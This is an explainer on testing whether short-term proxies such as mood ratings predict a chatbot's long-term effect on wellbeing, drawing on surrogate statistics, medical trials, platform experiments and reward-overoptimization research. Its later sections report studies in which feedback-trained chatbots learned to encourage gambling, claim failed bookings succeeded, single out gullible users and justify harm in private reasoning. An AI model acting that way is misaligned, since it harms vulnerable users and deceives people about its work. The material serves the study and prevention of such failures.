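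|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9% to 37% |
| 100,000 | 3% to 16% |

With 10,000 people and a bypassing share of 20%, the test flagged a violation in about 14% of trials. A larger trial shifts the range toward smaller violations but does not eliminate it. With ten times as many people, the standard errors shrink by a factor of about 3.2, so the test can detect smaller violations. But the index's intervals also narrow, so smaller violations are enough to put the truth outside them. Chen located both ends of the range for only one type of simulation and does not claim that every setting has such a range.

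In that simulation the bypassing effect had the same sign as the rest, so the index gave an estimate that was too low but had the right sign. The sign would be wrong only if the bypassing effect were opposite to the rest and larger. The test's chance of detecting such an effect depends on the effect's absolute size. With 10,000 people, the test detects a bypassing effect of about 0.056 standard deviations of the outcome half the time. A chatbot that improved wellbeing by 0.03 standard deviations through mood and reduced it by 0.05 through some other route would therefore pass more often than not, even though its users would be worse off.

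Chen found the same problem in a real retail experiment, in which a shop sent marketing emails to two thirds of 64,000 customers. The surrogate was a visit to the shop's website and the outcome was a purchase. Emails raised the share of customers who visited from 10.6% to 16.7%. Since about 6.2% of all visitors bought something, the extra visits should have added about 0.37 percentage points to the purchase rate. The rate rose by 0.50 points instead, because visitors who had received an email were also more likely to buy (6.4% against 5.4%).

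To see whether an analyst would have noticed the violation, Chen repeatedly hid a random 80% of the purchase outcomes and ran the methods on the rest. The surrogate index had a bias of 24.9%, and its intervals contained the full-data effect only 7.2% of the time. The test flagged a problem on 11% of 500 random splits. Even with all the data, the difference in buying among visitors was not statistically significant after adjusting for customers' characteristics, so an analyst who looked for the violation directly would still have been unsure.

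Detecting an index's error can take a lot of data. In a similar advertising experiment with nearly 14 million people, the index underestimated the effect by 49% at full size, and the test flagged this every time. In random subsamples of 300,000 people, the index's intervals never contained the full-data effect, but the test flagged a problem in only about a fifth of the subsamples.

A trial can therefore reject a proxy with some confidence, but a pass is much weaker evidence that the proxy is valid. Chen advises using PPI++ as the main analysis and not treating a passed test as proof that the index is valid. In the simulations, relying on the index whenever the test did not reject it produced intervals that contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

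PPI++ produced intervals that were too narrow in small subsamples of the advertising data, where the comparison group contained only a few purchases. Rare serious harms from a chatbot would cause the same problem. If the developer surveys only the first people to join about later outcomes, and the treatment's effect is larger for people who join afterwards, every method underestimates the overall effect, by about a third in one simulation.

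As another compromise, Liu and colleagues choose among several surrogate-based estimates by comparing them with an estimate that doesn't assume Prentice's condition. Their procedure still needs later outcomes from at least some people in the trial.

A biased index may still be good enough for deciding which changes to launch, since that depends mainly on the sign of the effect. Chen simulated a company that ran 200 small experiments and launched every change with a significant positive result. Decisions based on the surrogate index missed 40% of the achievable benefit, compared with 74% for PPI++, whose estimates were often too imprecise to justify a launch. When Chen made a tenth of the experiments sign-reversing, the index still did better overall, but the number of harmful launches rose from 0.2 to 3.2 per 200 experiments. The scoring treated harm as no worse than an equal amount of missed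 benefit, which many people would not accept when the outcome is a chatbot's effect on its users' lives.

### Why passing on old versions does not certify a new policy

If the developer in the invented example had never built a flattering version, the trial would have included only the other three. Mood would have predicted every held-out effect exactly, and the proxy would have passed. The developer might then have trained a policy to raise mood, and the policy might have learned to flatter.

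For any version, we can write

effect on wellbeing = 0.2 × effect on mood + effect through other routes.

In the three harmless versions, the last term is zero. Passing the test shows that it was zero for changes designers had already thought of. Training on mood rewards anything that raises the first term, whatever happens to the second, so it may produce other changes. For example, a policy might learn to end chats before a difficult subject comes up. If no past version did this, past trials contain no information about how much it harms later outcomes.

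Bibaut and colleagues' result has the same limitation. They prove that a rule learned from past randomized experiments can predict the effect of a new treatment, even when some of that effect reaches the outcome by a route that bypasses the main surrogate. But they assume that another short-term measure responds to that route, and that past treatments varied enough to show how the route affects the outcome. A trained policy that uses a new route breaks the second assumption, and possibly the first.

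Optimizing against a surrogate index has worked well in at least one business. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) used one to decide which digital subscribers of *The Boston Globe* should get a discount. The index predicted long-term revenue from six months of payments and reading habits. In an experiment with about 45,000 subscribers, a targeting rule learned from the index performed about as well as one learned from the actual long-term outcomes, and better than one learned from simple short-term proxies. They estimate that the approach brought in $4–5 million more over three years than the newspaper's usual practice.

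In the *Globe* experiments, the algorithm could only choose who got which offer. The first experiment had a single discount, and the second had six options, including a thank-you email and a gift card. Every option had been part of a randomized experiment, and the algorithm could not create new ones. Training a chatbot, by contrast, can change the wording of every reply. The *Globe* result is therefore good evidence for using a validated index to choose among tested versions of a chatbot, but weak evidence for training a new one on that index.

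Training could also raise mood by far more than the one point seen in the hypothetical trial. That risks extremal failure, even if the policy raises mood only in the ways seen in the trial.

How much developers can learn from a pass therefore depends largely on which versions they choose. A trial of five versions that differ mainly in tone provides little evidence about a policy that learns when to end a conversation. Developers can make the test harder by including versions that also differ in what they do, and by recording outcomes that mood might not reflect, such as time with friends. The hardest test would hold out a version that a developer had already trained, on a small scale, to raise the proxy.

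## How often have short-term measures misled medicine and online platforms?

Few chatbot trials have run long enough to test a proxy against later outcomes. Doctors and online platforms have made such comparisons for decades, and their records give a rough idea of how often a short-term measure is misleading.

### The arrhythmia trial

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to hope that the drugs would also save lives.

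The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested this. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) says that the researchers first tried three drugs on 2,309 patients, and in 75% of them one of the drugs suppressed the extra beats. The researchers then randomly assigned only those patients to an active drug or a placebo, so everyone in the comparison had already responded well on the short-term measure.

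Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, turned out to kill people. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking them died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). That is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. Non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from arrhythmia, which doctors had hoped to prevent, were also more common with the drugs (33 against 9). The researchers stopped this part of the trial. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, a case report and literature review, reports that a follow-up trial of the third drug also ended early because of higher mortality.

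Extra beats predicted death, so a study of untreated patients would have supported using them as a surrogate. But the drugs had other effects, which the correlation between extra beats and death could not have revealed. Safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to new rhythm disturbances, especially in people with heart disease.

One trial can't show how common such reversals are, and its result may not apply even to other heart patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors wrongly extended the finding to conditions the trial never studied.

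### How well surrogates predict survival

Cancer research has a more systematic record. Its usual surrogates are tumour response (whether a tumour shrinks) and progression-free survival (how long a patient lives without the cancer getting worse). Statisticians check separately whether patients who do better on the surrogate live longer and whether treatments that improve the surrogate lengthen life. This matches the distinction between comparing users and comparing chatbots.

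A short-term measure can correlate with survival among individual patients even when treatments' effects on that measure are a poor guide to their effects on survival. *Surrogate endpoints in advanced sarcoma trials* analyses 14 randomized trials with 2,846 patients. Among individual patients, progression-free survival at 12 months had a rank correlation of 0.66 with overall survival. But treatments' effects on this surrogate were only weakly associated with their effects on overall survival, and the same was true of two similar surrogates.

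The evidence from other cancers is mixed. *A systematic review of meta-analyses assessing the validity of tumour response endpoints* (Cooper, Tappenden and colleagues, 2020) examined 63 studies of 20 cancer types. How strongly tumour response was associated with survival varied widely, even within studies, and the type of cancer didn't explain the variation. According to *Trial Design for Cancer Immunotherapy*, treatments' effects on either common surrogate are usually weakly or moderately associated with their effects on survival.

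Some surrogates do work. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes disease-free survival, the time until a relapse or death, as a good surrogate for overall survival after surgery for colon cancer, stomach cancer and melanoma, among others. In lung cancer, *Surrogate endpoints for overall survival in chemotherapy and radiotherapy trials* reports a squared correlation of 0.83 between the two measures among patients who had chemotherapy alongside surgery. Part of the reason may be that disease-free survival includes deaths, so it overlaps with overall survival in a way that a mood rating does not overlap with wellbeing six months later.

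A surrogate that works for one treatment may also fail for another. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* (Belin, Tan and colleagues, 2020) says that researchers must validate progression-free survival separately for each disease and each intervention. In medicine, researchers often skip this validation. A 2024 review in the medical journal *JAMA*, as summarized by Emory University, looked at 37 surrogate markers that companies can use to win US approval for drugs for chronic diseases. For 22 of them (59%), the reviewers found no published meta-analysis of how strongly the marker was associated with any clinical outcome.

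These figures don't show how often reversals happen. A weak association usually means that the surrogate can't predict how much a treatment will help, which is less serious than the treatment doing harm. The figures also concern survival, which is much easier to measure than wellbeing.

### What the platforms report

Online platforms run far more experiments than medicine does, and large platforms run more than 10,000 a year. Most are A/B tests, in which a company shows a changed version of its product to randomly chosen users. In August 2026, Sigerson and colleagues published the conclusions of a one-day workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. The workshop's main example was using only a week of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how a change to a ranking algorithm, which decides what users see, would affect the number of daily users six months later.

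Most participants thought it rare for a change to have opposite short-term and long-term effects. They suspected that published work overstates the problem because reversals make interesting stories. In 2012, Microsoft researchers reported that they couldn't find any experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

The most detailed evidence comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) analysed 1,098 changed versions of the company's personalization algorithms. They used the first 14 days of an outcome to predict its average over 63 days. The prediction would have led to the same launch decision as the full 63-day result about 95% of the time.

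That figure sounds better than it is, because most changes weren't worth launching. The two-month result supported 79% of the launches that the two-week prediction recommended, and the prediction found only 65% of the changes that the two-month result supported. Together with the 95%, these percentages imply roughly the following decisions for every 1,000 versions.

| Two-week prediction | Two-month result: launch | Two-month result: don't launch |
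|---|---|---|
| Launch | 62 | 17 |
| Don't launch | 33 | 888 |

A company that never launched anything would agree with the two-month results about 90% of the time. Corrected for chance, the prediction's agreement with those results is about 0.69, which is good but not nearly perfect. The comparison also somewhat favors the prediction, because the first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average.

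The evidence on reversals is more reassuring. None of the roughly 86 versions recommended for launch by the two-week prediction was significantly harmful in the two-month results. If the versions are treated as independent, this is compatible with a true rate of up to roughly 3%, and smaller harms could have gone unnoticed. Zhang and colleagues argue that, for a company that wants to launch good changes quickly, the time saved probably outweighs the missed opportunities.

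Even when an effect keeps the same sign, its size can change a lot. Pinterest found that adding notification badges raised daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% in the long run. At Pandora, a music service, the effects of changing the number of advertisements could more than double between two months and a year. Because of changes like these, a ranking of two proxies, or two versions of a chatbot, based on short-term effects could be wrong even if no effect changes sign.

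*Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2025) compared 70 metrics across more than 300 experiments on a large recommendation system. The more sensitive metrics, those that more often showed a significant short-term effect, tended to correlate less with the long-term goal. The short-term version of the goal itself had the highest correlation but was the least sensitive. By combining metrics, the researchers created proxies that were eight times as sensitive as the goal and consistently moved in the same direction. Developers can therefore partly overcome this trade-off if they have data from enough past experiments.

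### Where the effects reversed

The workshop participants named three situations in which reversals are more common: changes to the quality or relevance of content, games that push players too hard to spend money, and certain pricing experiments. The best-known cases involve content quality.

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group after three months |
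| Facebook showed users only relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | Time spent above the comparison group after a year |
| Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking for a random group of users | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |

Sigerson and colleagues give no size for Facebook's notification effect and no percentages for the three later effects. They took the YouTube and quality-term cases from an earlier workshop paper by Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. Its YouTube figures come from an executive's account in a book, and its Facebook figures come from an internal document and another book. The cases are plausible, but outsiders can't check the data.

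In the first two cases, a company relying on the early results would have rejected a change that later increased use. The third case is closer to the danger of training on a proxy, because the change looked good at first and then made things worse. Turning off the terms that penalized clickbait and pages built mainly to show ads had the largest effect.

In all three cases, people's reactions to single items conflict with their opinion of the service as a whole. Misleading headlines get clicks, but each click also leads the reader to expect disappointment. The losses appear only once enough people have changed their habits. Bing saw a similar pattern when it deliberately made its search results worse. People put more effort into refining their searches, which can look like greater engagement, and then gradually came back less often.

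The conflict can be sharpest among the most popular content. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook analysis in which posts with very high reach, especially the top 1% or 2%, were less likely than average to be called "good for the world" by users. Many participants in the earlier workshop had also found negative correlations between quality scores and engagement.

YouTube had a related problem with views, since clicks on a video don't show whether anyone enjoyed it. In 2012 the company began to use watch time in its recommendations as well. YouTube says this caused an immediate 20% drop in views, so a team that judged the change by views would have undone it. But according to Cunningham and colleagues, the company reported a long-term increase in retention, meaning that more users kept coming back.

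### Is flattery like clickbait?

A flattering chatbot resembles these cases because flattery makes a single reply more appealing but less accurate. Developers could therefore treat flattery as a content-quality problem and expect a higher than usual risk of reversal. The warm chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial became less appealing over time, which offers some support, although the trial varied warmth and not flattery.

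However, readers usually discover within a minute that a clickbait article doesn't deliver what its headline promised, and they can blame the site. If a chatbot wrongly reassures someone about a relationship, they may not find out for months, and may then blame the other person. Users who never connect the harm to the chatbot have no reason to leave. Usage could also stay high as satisfaction falls, since some people in Kirk and colleagues' trial came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

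Flattery is therefore likely to make short-term ratings misleading, much as clickbait does, but it may never cause the later drop in use that alerted the platforms. A developer who waited two years and saw good retention could still have harmed users' wellbeing. The platform cases are useful here mainly for identifying which changes to test for longer.

Facebook's quality-term experiment still looked beneficial after a month, which is about the length of the main chatbot trials. If chatbot effects take as long to reverse, those trials would end too early to show the reversal.

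### Metric gaming

A measure can also stop working because a team starts trying to raise it. One participant in the 2026 workshop called this metric gaming. In the participant's example, engagement after 7 days might predict engagement after 60 days across a company's past experiments, but a team could then raise the 7-day figure by sending users a notification every 7 days.

Suppose that in past tests, every 1% increase in users returning on day 7 went with a 0.8% increase on day 60. New notifications bring 5% more people back on day 7, so the old relationship predicts a 4% gain on day 60. But day-7 returns predicted day-60 returns because people who liked a product tended to come back to it. People who return because of a notification may like the product no more than before, and no notification goes out on day 60, so the actual gain could be zero.

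The team in this example knows that it is sending reminders, but training can produce a similar tactic that nobody intended. A chatbot trained to increase return visits might learn to leave advice unfinished, perhaps by offering to explain tomorrow what a friend's message really meant. Visits would rise, but the past data linking visits to satisfaction came from a chatbot that answered in full, so that link might no longer hold.

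Workshop participants generally agreed that a surrogate works well only for the class of experiments it was learned from. A surrogate learned from a company's notification tests could be very misleading for ranking changes, and it can become outdated even for notifications. Cancer researchers validate surrogates separately for each treatment for a similar reason. At least one participant disagreed, arguing that broader measures can apply across classes. Sigerson and colleagues suggest reconciling these views by asking whether two changes affect the outcome through the same mechanism.

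*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix tested a new proxy for long-term success on 123 past experiments, chosen because they resembled the future ones it would be used to judge. Netflix then adopted the proxy and has since calculated it for 257 tests. A comparable collection of chatbots trained on mood would be much harder to assemble.

### How much of this applies to chatbots?

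The best reason for optimism is that platforms have optimized hard for short-term engagement for years, and this has mostly served their long-term goals. Most large platforms rank content mainly by predicted engagement. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, the time those users spent over the next three months fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter users whom the company had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. However, the ranked feeds in these comparisons also included terms for quality, which may have prevented some of the damage from optimizing for engagement.

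The known reversals also cluster in a few recognizable types of change. Before training, a developer could therefore run longer tests on any proxy that rewards flattery, false reassurance or unnecessary messages. The workshop participants thought even a few long experiments were worth running to check a surrogate.

But the platforms' long-term goals are retention and revenue. Two-week use can predict two-month use because people keep up their habits, whether or not those habits are good for them. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking seldom have a measurable effect on wellbeing or satisfaction in a typical experiment. The effects may be tiny, or the experiments may be too short and the questionnaires too noisy to detect them. Either way, the platform record contains little evidence about users' wellbeing.

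Long-running company experiments are also an unrepresentative sample. Teams tend to stop ordinary tests early when the effects are very large in either direction, especially when a change is obviously bad. Long-term comparison groups are expensive, so companies usually reserve them for their most important changes. The surviving data therefore contain few dramatic effects from ordinary tests and more evidence about helpful changes than harmful ones. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time is scarce, so "rare" is an informed judgement by people who have seen many experiments rather than a measured rate.

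The 2026 paper suggests that chatbot developers may face a similar prediction problem when they adjust a model or its system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. The platforms' low rate of reversals seems a reasonable starting assumption for a small edit of this kind when the outcome is continued use. Training a model on a proxy is different because it selects the changes that raise the proxy most.

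An example shows how much this selection can matter. Suppose a developer could make 1,000 small changes to a chatbot, and 20 of them would improve users' mood but reduce their later wellbeing. A change picked at random would have a 2% chance of being harmful in this way. Suppose also that, because flattery easily cheers people up, 10 of those 20 changes raise mood by more than half a point, while only 10 of the other 980 do. If training keeps only the changes that raise mood by more than half a point, half of those it keeps will be harmful. A developer who had correctly measured the 2% rate in years of ordinary product tests could still badly underestimate how often training would keep harmful changes.

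## What does a small trial optimization against the proxy reveal?

Platform experiments test changes that people have designed, but training produces changes that nobody designed. A developer can see which of these the proxy rewards by first running a small trial optimization. The developer takes a policy that will not be deployed, optimizes it against the proxy, and asks independent judges whether the new replies serve users worse than the old ones.

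The trial that takes the least compute uses best-of-n selection, which amounts to repeating a tail audit at several values of n. A short training run takes more compute, but it can produce replies that the starting policy would almost never write. Either way, the developer should save results at several levels of optimization pressure to see where any damage begins.

A training trial also needs an automatic source of scores. This can be a reward model or a simulated user, which is a language model instructed to react as a person would.

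### What to keep out of training

A policy can learn the quirks of whatever scores it, so the developer needs to test it with judges, users and situations not used in training.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, ran trials of this kind on general-purpose assistants. They trained copies of one small model in conversations of up to five exchanges, varying only the simulated user. Two judge models scored each conversation, and their average score was the reward. For automatic testing, they used three other judge models, because an assistant can overfit to the biases of the judges that train it. They also had 283 people talk to the assistants and say which they preferred.

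One assistant trained with an ordinary language model told to play a user. Its reward rose during training, but people preferred it to the untrained original only 51% of the time, no better than chance. New judge models would not have caught this failure on their own, since on a separate set of tasks the three test judges favoured every assistant trained with a role-playing user over the original, by at least 55% to 45%.

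Changing the simulated user revealed more. Suh and colleagues had also fine-tuned a simulator on messages from real users. Assistants trained with role-playing users did much worse with this simulator, but the assistant trained with it also did well with the role-playing users. People preferred that assistant to the original 58% of the time. Testing with a second, differently built simulator is therefore an easy check to run before recruiting people.

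The developer needs two test sets, one of new conversations with the same kinds of user as in training and one of conversations that differ more from the training data. The second set shows whether a harmful habit spreads beyond the training prompts. The first is needed because a policy may behave well in unfamiliar conversations but badly in the kind where training rewarded bad behaviour.

### The overoptimization curves of 2022

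The best-known trials of this kind are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for tracking true quality during optimization, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller reward models as proxies, using the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of replies. They then optimized policies against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

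They measured optimization pressure as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, they calculated the KL divergence as ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The gold score started at zero and followed

gold score = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

gold score = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the improvement fades. With best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, where the KL is four times its value at the peak.

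Dividing the best-of-n score by d gives α − βd, which is a straight line, so a developer can in principle estimate the peak from a trial that stops before it. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Draws | d | Gold score | Gold score ÷ d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 1.15 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 0.51 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 0.37 |

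The first three rows are enough to locate the peak at about 1,400 draws, although the gold score is still rising at 64 draws. Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested their formula in a similar way. They chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000.

The estimated peak is very sensitive to small errors in the gold score, though. If β were 0.15, the gold score at 64 draws would be 1.31 instead of 1.15, but the peak would move from 1,400 draws to about 180,000. A gold score based on human ratings of a few hundred replies could easily be off by 0.16.

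A small policy might show roughly where a larger one will fail, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL. The researchers tried only those two sizes.

A KL measured in a best-of-n trial doesn't carry over to training, because reinforcement learning used far more KL to achieve the same change in quality. The two methods looked more alike on a plot of gold score against proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

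The main limitation for wellbeing is that the "true" score came from another model. The curves show how a small reward model departs from a large one and leave out any gap between the large model's labels and what people want, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton acknowledge. Khalaf, Yano and their colleagues later showed that a rise followed by a fall is only one possible shape. A developer who fits the 2022 formula to three points therefore assumes a peak that may not exist or may already have passed.

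### Training on simulated thumbs-ups

Reward-model curves can show that quality fell, but a developer also needs to know what the policy has started doing. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and examined their behaviour in four kinds of conversation.

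| Conversation | Set-up | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | A user describes a harmful habit, such as gambling, and wants support for it | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky step | A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
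| Political questions | The question hints at the user's opinions | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations. In most of the experiments, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an openly available chatbot that had already had safety training. A language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In every round, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They then applied Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which makes replies like the thumbs-ups more likely and replies like the thumbs-downs less likely. The updated chatbot produced the conversations for the next round.

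Before training, the policy behaved acceptably in almost every conversation outside the risky-advice set. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling addiction was considering taking medication from work to sell. The trained policy praised the plan and told her how to avoid being noticed. The method has no special way to search for such replies, so milder versions must first have appeared by chance and received slightly better ratings. The same kinds of harm emerged in three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

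Remedies such as adding safety data or filtering out harmful conversations worked only partially, and sometimes made the manipulation subtler.

### How the harm found susceptible users

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. This is unrealistic for therapy-style talk, since many people would rate a chatbot badly for encouraging their drinking. Williams and colleagues therefore created two kinds of user. "Gameable" users, who came across as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, rated harmful encouragement highly, while users who came across as independent did not.

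Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while treating everyone else appropriately. A simple calculation shows why ratings reward this. Suppose a harmful reply gains g rating points with a gameable user and loses l points with anyone else. If p is the chance that the user is gameable, the harmful reply raises the expected rating when

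p × g > (1 − p) × l.

If g and l are equal and p is 2%, encouraging everyone loses points. But if something in a user's profile raises p to 90%, encouraging that user gains points, so training rewards a policy for telling the users apart.

The clue need not be related to gullibility. In one variation the only difference was the user's favourite colour, and the policy learned to harm users who liked red. In another, both kinds of user started with identical profiles and messages, so the policy could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

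Standard tests could easily have missed the harmful behaviour. The researchers ran a test of toxic language and two tests of sycophancy, which check whether a chatbot changes its answer to a quiz question or its opinion of a poem to suit the user. Many of the harmful policies scored about the same as the original model, and the one trained on risky advice became less sycophantic. When 2% of users were gameable, the scores were no different from the original model's. The test prompts contained none of the clues that set off the harmful behaviour.

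GPT-4o-mini, which judged the replies, usually flagged open encouragement of harm but often missed subtle steering. It didn't count encouragement of overeating or overspending as harmful unless its input also showed that the user was gullible, which is another reason to show judges the user's history. A random sample of 400 conversations would contain only about eight gameable users, so there is also reason to include many of them in the trial deliberately.

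Reading a policy's reasoning may not reveal the problem. When Williams and colleagues gave trained policies a private scratchpad, the reasoning almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, so a developer who took it at face value would conclude that the policies meant well.

Williams and colleagues assumed that some users reward harmful replies. They also made the booking tool fail every time and gave users who took the risky step a good experience afterwards. They acknowledge that these details are unrealistic. But they didn't instruct the policy to lie about bookings or look for signs that a user was gullible. The trial is good evidence that training can produce such tactics when users rate them highly. It can't show how many real users would do so, or how often a deployed chatbot would behave this way.

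### The simulated lonely person

Users give thumbs-ups immediately, so we learn little from those experiments about harm that builds up. In *Loneliness as a Case Study for Social Reward Misalignment*, Adorno, Moharir and Kandala simulate a person whose loneliness drifts over time. Repeated short-term comfort adds to a cumulative harm variable. They compare agents trained on engagement with agents trained on long-term wellbeing, and find that the engagement-trained ones provide immediate relief without reducing the underlying loneliness.

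Much of this result follows from the assumption that repeated comfort does harm. A simpler version with invented numbers shows why. Each day for 30 days, a chatbot either comforts a lonely person or encourages them to call a friend. Comfort lowers that day's loneliness by 2 points but raises loneliness by c points on every later day. Encouragement lowers that day's loneliness by 1 point and has no later effect. Suppose comfort always produces more engagement than encouragement.

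| Later harm from each comforting reply (c) | Total reduction from daily comfort | Total reduction from daily encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 points | 30 points |
| 0.05 | 38 points | 30 points |
| 0.10 | 17 points | 30 points |

An agent trained on engagement chooses comfort in every row. That policy is better for the person than daily encouragement in the first two rows and worse only in the last. Whether the proxy is safe depends on c, which a simulation can't measure because c is one of its inputs.

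Kirk and colleagues detected no effect on emotional health in their trial, which suggests that any accumulated harm from warmth was small over four weeks. The harm could be larger over a year or for people who seek comfort compulsively.

A simulation like this can still help a developer work out what to measure. In the invented example, a study would have to distinguish a later effect of 0.05 points from one of 0.10. It would also have to run long enough for the effects to add up, because comfort looks better in every row over a single day.

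### Do simulated users react like real ones?

Simulated users tend to be too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real participants on 165 tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, showed little realistic frustration and gave more positive feedback than the real participants. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a simulated user who wanted logo and banner images, received none and still called the result perfect. Telling a simulator to be less patient may not be enough. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) reports that simulated shoppers in ConvApparel, a Google study of shopping conversations, still didn't behave realistically when told to quit if they became too annoyed.

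Simulated users whose ratings are uniformly too high would not spoil a trial. It matters much more whether their reactions shift as real people's would when the chatbot's behaviour changes. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) tested this for disagreement.

Huang took real conversations in which ChatGPT had challenged or endorsed a user's belief. Several language models then wrote the user's next message, and Huang compared how often real and simulated users disputed what the chatbot said.

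| Who replied | Pushed back after a challenge | Pushed back after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (about 200 conversations) | 43.4% | 23.6% |

Real users objected more often when the chatbot disagreed with them than when it agreed. Luna objected equally often in both cases, because it responded mainly to whether the chatbot was right. When the chatbot endorsed a belief that a judge model considered wrong, real users pushed back 12% of the time and Luna 58%. In one such case, Luna corrected a mistaken claim about black holes that its own character had just made.

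This difference could make a dangerous proxy look safe. Flattery often means agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. Luna would object to more than half of such replies and presumably rate many of them badly, so a policy trained on its ratings might learn to avoid flattery. Real users would rarely object, and training on their ratings could teach the policy to flatter.

Huang's results are tentative because language models assigned nearly all the labels and the chatbot did not challenge or endorse users at random. Sol and Opus came much closer than Luna to the real difference between challenges and endorsements, even though they pushed back too often overall, so a developer would have to check each simulator separately. Showing Luna examples of real replies didn't help. Telling it to use only knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the chatbot agreed, restored a realistic difference,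 but Luna still disputed most challenges it judged wrong.

Other findings are more favourable. *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulators given profiles of different users can be an effective, low-cost substitute for human evaluation. Huang also cites PRISM-X, a 2026 study of personalized chatbots in which participants and their simulated twins showed similar slopes. Training on real messages appears to help more than using a larger model. When Suh and colleagues used a larger simulator fine-tuned on such messages, the resulting assistant's win rate over the original rose from 68% to 75% on their automatic test, while larger role-playing simulators brought no clear gain.

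The evidence is thinnest for vulnerable users. In *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models* (2026), three graduate students in clinical psychology judged the paper's simulated help-seekers more psychologically plausible than those of Eeyore, an earlier simulator, in 71% of comparisons. This doesn't show that the simulated help-seekers would respond to a flattering chatbot as real people in distress do. According to Huang, *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* found that simulated customers understate real differences between groups. A trial with the same fault could hide harm to a susceptible minority.

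None of these comparisons followed anyone's wellbeing. A simulator can imitate the message someone sends next because developers have millions of such messages. But developers have very little data on how the same people were doing three months later, so a simulated user's later wellbeing is mostly an assumption.

### When the full run is stronger or longer

Suppose a trial raises the average predicted mood rating from 6.0 to 7.2 and the judges find no harm. This supports training up to about 7.2 on the same kinds of conversation, but a full run that reaches 8.5 has gone beyond what the judges examined. Because the proxy score is better than KL for comparing methods, the developer could pause the full run at 7.2 and have people examine its replies before continuing. That review should be thorough, because training may have raised the score to 7.2 by changing the replies in different ways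 than best-of-n did.

The trial should also copy the planned training recipe as closely as possible, since the recipe strongly affected onset in *SimHack*.

A small trial can miss failures that the policy learns only with more data. The post *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, about the experiments in the paper of the same name, suggests that the number of gameable users may matter more than their share. If 2% of users are gameable, a trial with 5,000 conversations includes about 100 with gameable users, while a full run with a million includes about 20,000. The trial might provide too few examples for the policy to learn who these users are. Overrepresenting them would help, but only if the developer already knows what makes someone gameable.

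Conversation length is harder to compensate for. The conversations in the experiments by Williams and colleagues lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and the policies were not significantly more harmful. They attribute this to a weak training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. A trial with long conversations may therefore show no extra harm only because the optimizer was too weak.

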